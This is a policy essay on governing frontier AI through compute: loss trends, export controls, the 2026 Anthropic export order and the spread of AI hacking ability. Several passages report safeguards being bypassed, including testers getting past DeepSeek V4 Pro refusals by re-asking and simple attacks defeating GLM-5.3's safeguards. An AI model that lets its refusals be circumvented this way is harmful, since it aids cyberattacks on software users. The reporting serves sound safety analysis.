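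Gundlach and colleagues accept this exception to their own argument. They cite research on board games suggesting that a player whose compute grows exponentially might keep extending its lead over its rival. Diminishing returns may set in again once both sides approach perfect play, but trading and cyberattacks are far from that point.

A model that has reached the floor on prediction error has nothing left to learn from predicting human text. Reinforcement learning removes that limit, because a model rewarded for solving problems can find methods that no human text contains. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their analysis applies to this kind of training.

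The evidence since then suggests that it does not apply, at least not in terms of loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss after initial training but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's index gives o3 a similar score, and the frontier on that index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is more than a year and a half of frontier progress.

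It is less clear how fast the returns to reinforcement learning diminish. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps", in which each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount to the score. This pattern cannot continue indefinitely on a test with a maximum score. If it held, though, a leader that kept ten times its rivals' compute would stay the same distance ahead, as in the three-actor example, and a leader whose budget grew faster than its rivals' would pull away.

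The gains may also be narrower than they appear on a general index. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. One explanation it gives is that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

### The 2026 acceleration in loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the first public record of how well the company's models predict text after initial training. The record gives the log-perplexity, another name for loss, of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out material from OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should share such figures as a basis for common safety standards.

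In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, OpenAI's models improved more in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it. The size of the jump depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

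Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. With the values in the convergence argument, the leader removes about a third of its remaining error every year, so each year's fall in loss should be about a third smaller than the last. If the scaling law is unchanged and effective compute had been doubling every year, a sevenfold speed-up would require it to start growing 128-fold a year.

One explanation for the steep line is that the earlier period was abnormally slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls reports from that period that scaling up initial training was no longer worthwhile, and says GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI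 failed to scale up for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. If this explanation is right, the line is steep partly because a backlog of research is being used up, and it should flatten again. AI doing a growing share of research would be a more lasting cause, and METR thinks it explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

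The measurement is also open to doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test material is small. Mowshowitz doubts that it is an artefact but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

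Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference between the companies comes from how flat OpenAI's curve was before then. The two companies used different test material, so their loss levels are not comparable. A milder version of the same pattern at a second company makes it less likely that the pattern is purely an artefact, but also makes seven times look high as an estimate for the industry.

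The acceleration counts against the convergence argument's forecast that the leaders' loss will fall more slowly every year. If followers can copy the new methods, shared progress speeds up and the gap closes sooner, but if the methods stay secret, the leader gains an advantage beyond its spending. Suppose that advantage were worth another threefold improvement every year. In the $1,000 example, the largest gap would rise from 0.20 to 0.30 and come after 2.7 years instead of 3.3. After ten years the gap would be 0.10 instead of 0.09. A secret method can therefore make the leader's advantage much larger for several years without changing the model's long-run result, as long as loss really has a floor.

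Two broader measures of capability, Epoch AI's index and METR's own, show no break in early 2026. Techkoll describes an early note in which METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Progress in that skill can raise test scores with little change in loss, and loss can fall without a matching jump in scores.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The new figures are therefore weaker evidence about the leaders' overall advantage than a sevenfold acceleration suggests, and a future convergence in loss would not prove that their advantage had disappeared.

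### Observations that would favour each side

If the convergence argument is right, the gap for training budgets at the frontier in 2023 should be largest around 2027 and then narrow. A gap still growing in 2029 would be strong evidence against the paper's values, though with the older exponent the peak would not come until about 2032. The comparison has to use models trained on a fixed budget without distillation, because a small distilled model's progress may come from its teacher model.

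A direct test would compare leaders' and followers' models on the same new text, using loss per character because developers split text into tokens differently. OpenAI's record can't be used for this because it includes only OpenAI's models. If the followers' loss had also fallen unusually fast since early 2026, the methods behind the acceleration would have already spread. If it had kept falling at its earlier rate, the leaders' advantage in initial training would be growing.

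The best evidence on capabilities would come from private tests of long tasks, where ceilings and benchmark tuning matter least. Useful convergence would mean that the ratio between the task lengths leaders and followers can complete falls towards one. Mozilla's trend lines currently point towards convergence, because task length is doubling faster for open-weight models. But the companies behind those models are raising their budgets and can learn from the leaders' outputs, so their progress does not show what a fixed budget can do. A steady or rising ratio would support Pilz and colleagues' view, as would reinforcement learning scores that kept climbing with each tenfold increase in compute.

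The history of top-ranked models suggests that the biggest spenders have a lasting lead as a group, but not individually. GPT-4 was the top model on Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. But in Epoch AI's *Models*, which includes releases up to September 2026, the ten highest scores all belong to closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It would be hard to argue that the lead is widening if a developer with a tenth of their compute took first place without distilling their models.

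## The case for governing frontier developers through compute, premise by premise

If the largest spenders stay ahead for at least several years, governments can concentrate on a few companies. Pilz and colleagues recommend this approach. They expect large investors to encounter dangerous capabilities before anyone else does, so they want governments to make these companies test their models, assess the risks and share what they find. They doubt that the companies' own incentives will always lead them to address the most severe risks. Oversight of the largest users of compute should help with those risks "at least for a time". The case depends on four premises:

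1. The gravest new capabilities appear first in the most capable general models.
2. The most capable models need the most compute.
3. Compute on that scale is scarce and visible enough for a government to oversee.
4. Authority over compute gives authority over what developers do.

The argument depends on all four premises. If the second were false, for example, a regulator could watch every large data centre and still miss the developer it needed to oversee.

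### Dangerous capabilities and general models

GPT-4 fits the first premise. It was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and it showed abilities in mathematics and programming that no earlier model had. A more serious case arose in June 2026, when researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The concern, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), was that the models could then find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Both were general models and among the most capable in existence.

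Biology is the main exception, because specialised models of viral proteins could help someone develop a bioweapon without much training compute. Pilz and colleagues compare them to AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein shapes, which took about 10^20 FLOP to train. GPT-3, from the same year, took about a thousand times as much. One Nvidia B200 chip at 30% utilisation would do AlphaFold's amount of training computation in about 41 hours.

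No practical compute threshold can cover a model trained with as little compute as AlphaFold, about 10^20 FLOP, because a threshold that low would apply to anyone who rents a single chip for two days. The EU's threshold is 100,000 times higher. Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but at 10^23 FLOP, it was still a thousand times higher than AlphaFold's training compute.

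Defenders of the premise can reply that a specialised model helps with one step, and mainly helps people who already have the training and equipment for the others. A general model can guide a beginner through many steps and answer questions when something goes wrong. That is a good reason to worry more about untrained people using general models, but it is less reassuring about a trained group, which might need help with only one step. General models can also operate specialised programs, and then the small program's training compute is no guide to how dangerous the combination is. Pilz and colleagues claim only that most dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in compute-intensive general models. The exceptions are consistent with that claim, but they mean that compute controls do not cover a potentially catastrophic kind of risk.

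Developers who do not test rigorously may also miss a capability that appears first at the frontier, and the public, including people who want to cause harm, may find it before they do. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days when the US government intervened. The discovery was a weakness in the model's safeguards, not the hacking ability itself, and Anthropic maintained that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models shared it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic could withdraw the model because it ran on servers the company controlled, but nobody could have withdrawn it if Anthropic had published the weights.

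A regulator can therefore use the first premise to decide where to look, but it doesn't establish that looking will be enough. Testing has to start before release and continue afterwards. For the same reason, Pilz and colleagues advise frontier developers to give trusted researchers controlled access to their models' parameters rather than publish them.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the need for compute

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known challenge to the second premise. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, compares its final training run with that of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta used 30.84 million, about 11 times as many, on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek's total works out to about eight weeks on the roughly 2,000 chips it had for the run.

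DeepSeek came close to the leading American models even though the United States had kept its best chips from the company, so many people concluded that compute controls had failed.

The run also exposed a problem with compute thresholds. If each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second and runs at 35% utilisation, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and training Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.9 × 10^25. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is meant to pick out the most capable models, would therefore have applied automatically to Llama 3.1-405B but not to DeepSeek-V3.

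The 11-fold difference is less remarkable than it looks. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then five months of ordinary progress accounts for a factor of about 2.6. DeepSeek's own skill and any waste on Meta's side would account for the remaining factor of about four. The chip-hours also cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it.

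DeepSeek saved compute by using a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that needs less memory, and less precise arithmetic for some calculations. Larger companies can use all three. A developer that applied these methods to Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours would have 11 times DeepSeek's compute to spend on a better model. This is the performance effect. Amodei responded with this argument when DeepSeek's models attracted attention, as did Heim and Huang.

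Josephson goes further and argues that leaders gain more from these methods than DeepSeek did, because the most important ones work best at scale. Josephson's team tested several improvements on a small, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three that help models of every size gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5×, whereas published estimates of the Transformer's gain in large runs range from 10× to 50×. The team did not test the large-run gains itself, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with the evidence on scale-dependent gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

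On this view, export controls still slow a rival down, because a company with few chips struggles to find new methods that help only in large training runs. Josephson does not expect the controls to stop progress, because improvements that work at any scale will keep accumulating.

What has happened since 2024 mostly supports the premise. Efficient Chinese developers have followed the leaders closely, but the top-scoring models still come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend far more on compute. However, a lot of compute does not guarantee a place at the frontier. Meta used 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek and gained no lasting lead. A rule based on compute will therefore cover some companies that are not at the frontier, but giving a rich company unnecessary tests and paperwork does much less harm than missing a company that is at the frontier.

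**Training compute as a measure.** Gains from training after the initial stage raise a different doubt about this measure. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed how much this later training can add. Epoch AI observed early in 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It also found too little public data on the compute used in later training to work out a trend.

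A FLOP count that marked a frontier model in 2020 is a poor guide to what a model trained with that much compute can do today, because capabilities at a given level of compute change quickly. For example, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on the MMLU exam.

These cases weaken the link between capability and the compute used in one training run more than the link between capability and compute in general. Reinforcement learning, experiments and the production of synthetic data all use compute. Compute also determines how many copies of a finished model a developer can run, which affects how much harm the copies could do. This suggests placing duties on developers that control a very large amount of compute in total, instead of on each model above a threshold. Such a rule would cover a company that makes a modest base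 model dangerous through later training. But it would also cover companies that use most of their chips to recommend videos or sell advertising, so the regulator would have to ask what the chips were for.

### The supply of compute

Compute is becoming more plentiful. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Any fixed amount of compute therefore makes up a shrinking share of the total and becomes easier for a newcomer to obtain.

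The largest facilities have grown faster still. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It also estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute is therefore scarce only in the quantities needed to compete at the frontier.

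OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, own very little of the compute they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A government could therefore oversee both developers through their suppliers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large cloud providers should check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and develop ways to shut down harmful models quickly. They note that cloud companies have cut off customers before. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

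Cloud providers would have a conflict of interest in enforcing compute rules. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it, so it could gain commercially from enforcing a rule strictly or from seeing Anthropic's records. Amazon and Microsoft would police some of their largest customers. Cloud providers can supply useful information, but they should not decide alone whether to shut down a model.

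A supplier's records would also cover a lot of compute that isn't used for frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most resources had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third of the total, but as a rough guess, only half of that went to their AI laboratories. They used the rest for things like ranking posts and serving cloud customers.

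### What outsiders can see

The largest data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the biggest in November 2026, the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, had about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, compared with the 800 or so that the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028.

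Epoch AI finds such places through company announcements and news reports, then studies satellite images and building permits. When it does not know which chips a site contains, it estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. About 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI is a small research organisation without legal powers, so a government that could demand records should do much better.

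Sites under 100 megawatts are especially hard to find, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database of 86 sites covered only 44% of global AI compute by September 2026. Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia needs 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. At that ratio, the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 would need only about 4 megawatts, so a search for buildings the size of New Carlisle would miss it.

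Satellite images also cannot show what the chips are doing. One data centre may serve chatbot users, run thousands of experiments and train a model at the same time. Training one model across several sites would make it even harder to infer a training run from the buildings. To know whether a customer has started a frontier training run, a regulator needs records from the developer or the cloud company. Outside observation is most useful for checking those records. If a company has just filled a gigawatt data centre but reports no large training run, the regulator has reason to ask for an explanation.

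### Developers outside the regulating state's reach

Control over chips is largely American. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

Domestic production will not close that gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Fast memory is the bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of fast memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

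Smuggling of finished chips has been more successful. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. Some may have gone through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

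Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, counts shipments, smuggling, domestic chips and access to Western clouds, and reaches about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A second estimate, which adds up what Chinese companies would need for their workloads, gives 2.8 million, though its author admits to much more guesswork. Some of the figures so far look like this on one scale:

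| Compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's training cluster | about 2,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025, median estimate | 660,000 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | about 1.2 million |
| Compute available to Chinese companies | about 2.7 million |

The figure for Colossus 2 follows from Epoch AI's estimate that Horinger has 7% of its capacity.

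China's total compute supply is only a little more than twice that of one American data centre, and many companies share it. In that sense, export controls have kept frontier-scale compute scarce in China. But DeepSeek-V3's cluster was less than a thousandth of that supply, so no realistic limit on chips could have prevented the run. To stop every run of that size, a government would have to control almost every chip.

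Policy could quickly change the balance. In January 2026, the United States began to consider export applications case by case for some chips, including the H200, which computes about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also more than double China's present supply, as estimated by ChinaTalk. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on Chinese AI progress. The Council and Egan both favour tight controls. At first it was unclear how many chips would arrive, because Chinese customs officials blocked them.

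Chip scarcity has not kept Chinese developers far behind. In May 2026, Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and in July Kimi K3 came closer than that on general benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* also reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of models. The United States can limit the chips that Chinese developers train on, but it cannot set their testing standards or decide when they release their models, which many people outside China use.

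### Withholding chips and imposing duties

A government can offer or withhold chips to make a developer do something. It can also use a compute threshold to decide which developers have legal duties, and enforce those duties by other means. The fourth premise conflates these two uses of compute.

Control over compute works best before training. A company without enough chips cannot start a training run, whether or not it agrees with the rules. Once a model exists, withholding new chips does not change how it behaves, and its owner can usually run it on much less compute than training took. A cloud provider could still switch off the servers of a developer that rents them. But a government that wants its own companies to lead the world will hesitate to take their chips away, and the companies know that. Against a foreign developer, refusing to sell chips does more to slow its progress than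 to improve its conduct. The developer gains little by accepting American safety rules if it will not get the chips anyway.

The EU's AI Act uses compute as a marker of systemic risk, which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities. The power to designate matters for models like DeepSeek-V3, but the Commission has to identify them first.

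Since August 2026, the European Commission has had powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers. These powers come from control of a market and do not depend on Europe having the chips. If the United States has 72% of AI compute and China 10%, the rest of the world has less than a fifth. The Commission has direct authority over the conduct of companies that want European customers, including Chinese companies, which a chip embargo does not provide.

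The EU AI Act has gaps of its own. A company with few European customers can leave the EU market, and the Commission cannot delete copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Act mainly covers models that developers put on the European market, so a model that an American company uses only for its own research may fall outside the Act, even if it is the most capable model in the world.

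On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. His letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

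Two weeks later the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5. It ended the restrictions on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). DW reports that by then Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look proactively for security risks and deal with them.

The government changed a frontier developer's conduct in 18 days without restricting its access to chips. Stopping chip deliveries to Anthropic's data centres on 12 June would have achieved much less, because the models already existed. The government singled out the models because of what they could reportedly do once someone got past the safeguards, not because of a compute threshold.

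The legal tool did come from chip policy. The Commerce Department had regularly used private letters of this kind to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security considers the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it barred foreign nationals everywhere from accessing the models.

Mayer Brown finds the legal basis uncertain. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if it already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.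 The later November rule on cloud computing has a firmer legal basis because it controls chips, which are plainly exportable goods.

The letter also worked because Anthropic is an American company, ran the models itself and obeyed immediately. The same letter would have had no effect on a model whose weights were already public or on a developer in Beijing. The episode is good evidence that a state can quickly control its own closed developers, but little evidence about open-weight or foreign ones.

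**Choosing models by capability.** In August the US administration completed an officially voluntary framework under which some developers submit new models for government testing before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, judged by benchmarks, and exempts open American models. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models the framework covers because it is unpublished.

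Benchmarks measure the danger more directly than FLOP do. A rule based on them would cover a capable model that took little compute to train and exempt a huge model that was bad at hacking. But a regulator can apply benchmarks only once a model exists, and must rely on someone to run the tests honestly. Developers and officials may also disagree about what counts as state of the art. Compute is a cruder measure, but a developer knows it before training begins, which gives a regulator time to arrange testing and security. The two work better together, because a regulator can use compute to decide which developers must undergo tests and then use the results to decide what those developers must do next.

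The exemption for open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did, but not an open one, so testing before release matters more for open models. The exemption will do little harm if American open models stay well behind the frontier, but it would do more if an American company published the weights of a leading model.

Compute helps a government find the companies it wants to regulate, but whichever marker it chooses, it still needs legal authority to impose duties on them. Just Security argues that the June executive order behind the framework could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without an existing or new statute to support it. In Europe, legislation came first and compute was a way to apply it. The US government has been trying to get similar authority from export law, which Congress wrote for goods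 and technology that cross borders.

### Which developers, which risks and for how long

The case holds best for a small group of closed frontier developers, most of them American. They need more compute than anyone can easily hide, they depend on suppliers that the US government can reach, and they want to sell in markets where regulators can set conditions. Governments can partly reach Chinese developers through chip exports, overseas clouds and European sales. The case does not apply to a competent team with 2,000 chips and no need for foreign customers.

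The case for governing frontier developers through compute applies to risks that appear first in the most generally capable models, such as advanced hacking, and to risks that depend on running a very large number of copies of a model. It applies less well to risks that emerge only after a model is released, and hardly at all to small biological models.

How long this premise holds depends on whether it concerns a fixed level of capability or the frontier. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 times as much compute as the EU's threshold. If the compute needed for that level of capability falls 10-fold a year, a developer can reach it below the threshold after about ten months. If it falls 3-fold a year, that would take about 20 months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 less than six months later, using less compute than the threshold.

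Compute-based oversight therefore gives a government only months of control over any one capability. Governments can use that time to learn what a model can do before others have something similar, which is why Pilz and colleagues emphasize testing and information-sharing. Governments can oversee the frontier itself for much longer, because each new leading model starts well above the compute threshold. That depends on frontier training continuing to need exceptional amounts of compute. If performance flattened as the convergence argument predicts, and did so for dangerous capabilities as well as for loss, a large compute budget would no longer identify the developers most worth watching.

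## What compute controls cannot do once a capability has spread

Compute-based oversight gives a government a few months of control over a capability. After that, small companies, hobbyists and criminals can use it too, and a regulator has to deal with far more people, each using far less compute.

### Why the controls fail on small users

Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*. At one byte each, they fit in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The American cloud computing rule of November 2026 applies only at roughly 330 such chips or more, about 40 times as many. To find every copy of GLM-5.2, a regulator would have to inspect individual servers, nearly all of which do ordinary work.

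The number of actors that can train such a model also grows as costs fall. Suppose ten organisations can afford a $1 billion training run, and each tenfold cut in the price multiplies that number by ten. Then 1,000 organisations can afford the run at $10 million, and a million can at $10,000. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and hardware 1.4-fold, the price falls to $10 million in under two years and to $10,000 in a little over four.

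Even very good enforcement is likely to miss some attempts at misuse when there are hundreds of them. A regulator with a 99% chance of stopping each attempt has a 95% chance of stopping all of them if there are five, but less than a 1% chance if there are 500. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect regulating the creation of dangerous models to become increasingly difficult.

Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals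 by asking again.

### What a delay is worth

Compute controls can still slow an actor that has to train its own model. Cutting its compute to a tenth delays it by 6 to 20 months, depending on how fast costs fall. The delay ends early if any other developer publishes a comparable model, so its length depends on the least restricted developer able and willing to publish one.

Controls on large clusters also limit how many copies of a model one user can run. This helps against harms that need scale, such as attacking thousands of networks at once, but does little against those where a single success is enough.

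Heim and Pilz describe limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute as a way to "buy time", and they want governments to prepare tighter controls in advance for capabilities that are inherently difficult to defend against. The delay helps only if people use it. Before a dangerous capability reaches people who might misuse it, developers can test their models, warn governments, keep the weights private, and use their stronger models for defence. Governments can also control other things that an attacker needs.

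### Software can be patched, people cannot

How much these measures achieve depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy a capability makes attack compared with defence. Pilz and colleagues cite Garfinkel and Dafoe, who reviewed military technologies to see how this balance changes as both sides invest more. The effect varied greatly between technologies, and some, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker.

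Defenders have a good chance of protecting software. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the program's owner, and a single repair protects everyone who installs it. A developer with a better model can look for flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The developer can also run more copies of its model than attackers can, which would help even if the model were no better than theirs.

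A head start of a few months might give defenders enough time to repair an important program, but it would rarely be enough to develop a drug. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein predictor might not find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. A treatment also has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution. The first COVID-19 vaccines received authorisation about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast.

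| Measure | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and warnings | Owners learn which flaws to look for | Authorities learn which materials to control |
| Keeping weights private | Gives time to repair programs | Gives time, but defences take longer to build |
| Stronger models for defence | Can find and repair flaws in large numbers | Can suggest treatments, which still need trials |
| Control of other inputs | Little to control beyond a computer and a connection | DNA synthesis and laboratory equipment |

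The last row partly makes up for biology's disadvantages. Someone who learns from a model how to make a pathogen still needs materials and equipment. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work whichever model the customer used, so they don't weaken as training takes less compute. They do weaken if some suppliers refuse to screen or if laboratories can make the DNA themselves.

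DNA screening is therefore especially valuable as a safeguard for the small biological models that compute thresholds miss. For large general models that could guide a beginner through the work, the case for keeping the weights private is stronger in biology than in software, because a mistaken release is just as permanent and biology has no equivalent of a software patch.

Defensive AI also raises problems. An automated defender may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person, and protecting people from manipulation could mean monitoring their private messages. Pilz and colleagues add that companies may not build such defences unless governments pay for them or help build them. If the strongest models are hard to control, using them for defence may be unsafe.

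### The head start of April 2026

Cyber security provided a real test of these ideas after Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sharply raised AI's hacking ability in April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than putting it on general sale. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. In August, Epoch AI found that these programmes, and the restrictions on the two companies' public models, still controlled access to hacking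 ability at this level.

In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. By the autumn, software companies were fixing flaws at an extraordinary rate. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that some were fixing hundreds in a single update and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in October.

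How long the head start lasted depends on the ability. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, about two months after Mythos Preview's launch. SecureWorld reports that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted tests of finding flaws. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and in AISI's tests of whole attacks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from before April.

Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on a test of building attacks from real flaws. Both results were Z.ai's own. The company at first let only selected security partners use the model, so it had some critical period of its own before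 publishing the weights.

By late September, Fasano and colleagues had concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, which is a reason for caution about the comparison. The comparison also matters less than it seems, because someone who downloads GLM-5.3 can remove its safeguards.

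Barry's index for Epoch AI is more reassuring, placing GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Since GLM-5.3 was released in August, that makes it level with models from before Mythos Preview. Both findings can be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often or on easier targets. On that reading, defenders had roughly four to five months before the new kind of ability became public, and longer before it became public at full strength.

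The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that defenders used the time, but they don't show how much harm the programme prevented, because finding a flaw doesn't repair it and nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have found.

### Repairs that reach users too late

Users remain exposed to a software flaw until they install the patch, and attackers can use the published patch to find the flaw. To measure this danger, Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could build attacks from recent security patches. The model produced working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches and 8 of 21 Windows patches. Of the attacks described in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the slowest took about 5.7 hours to build.

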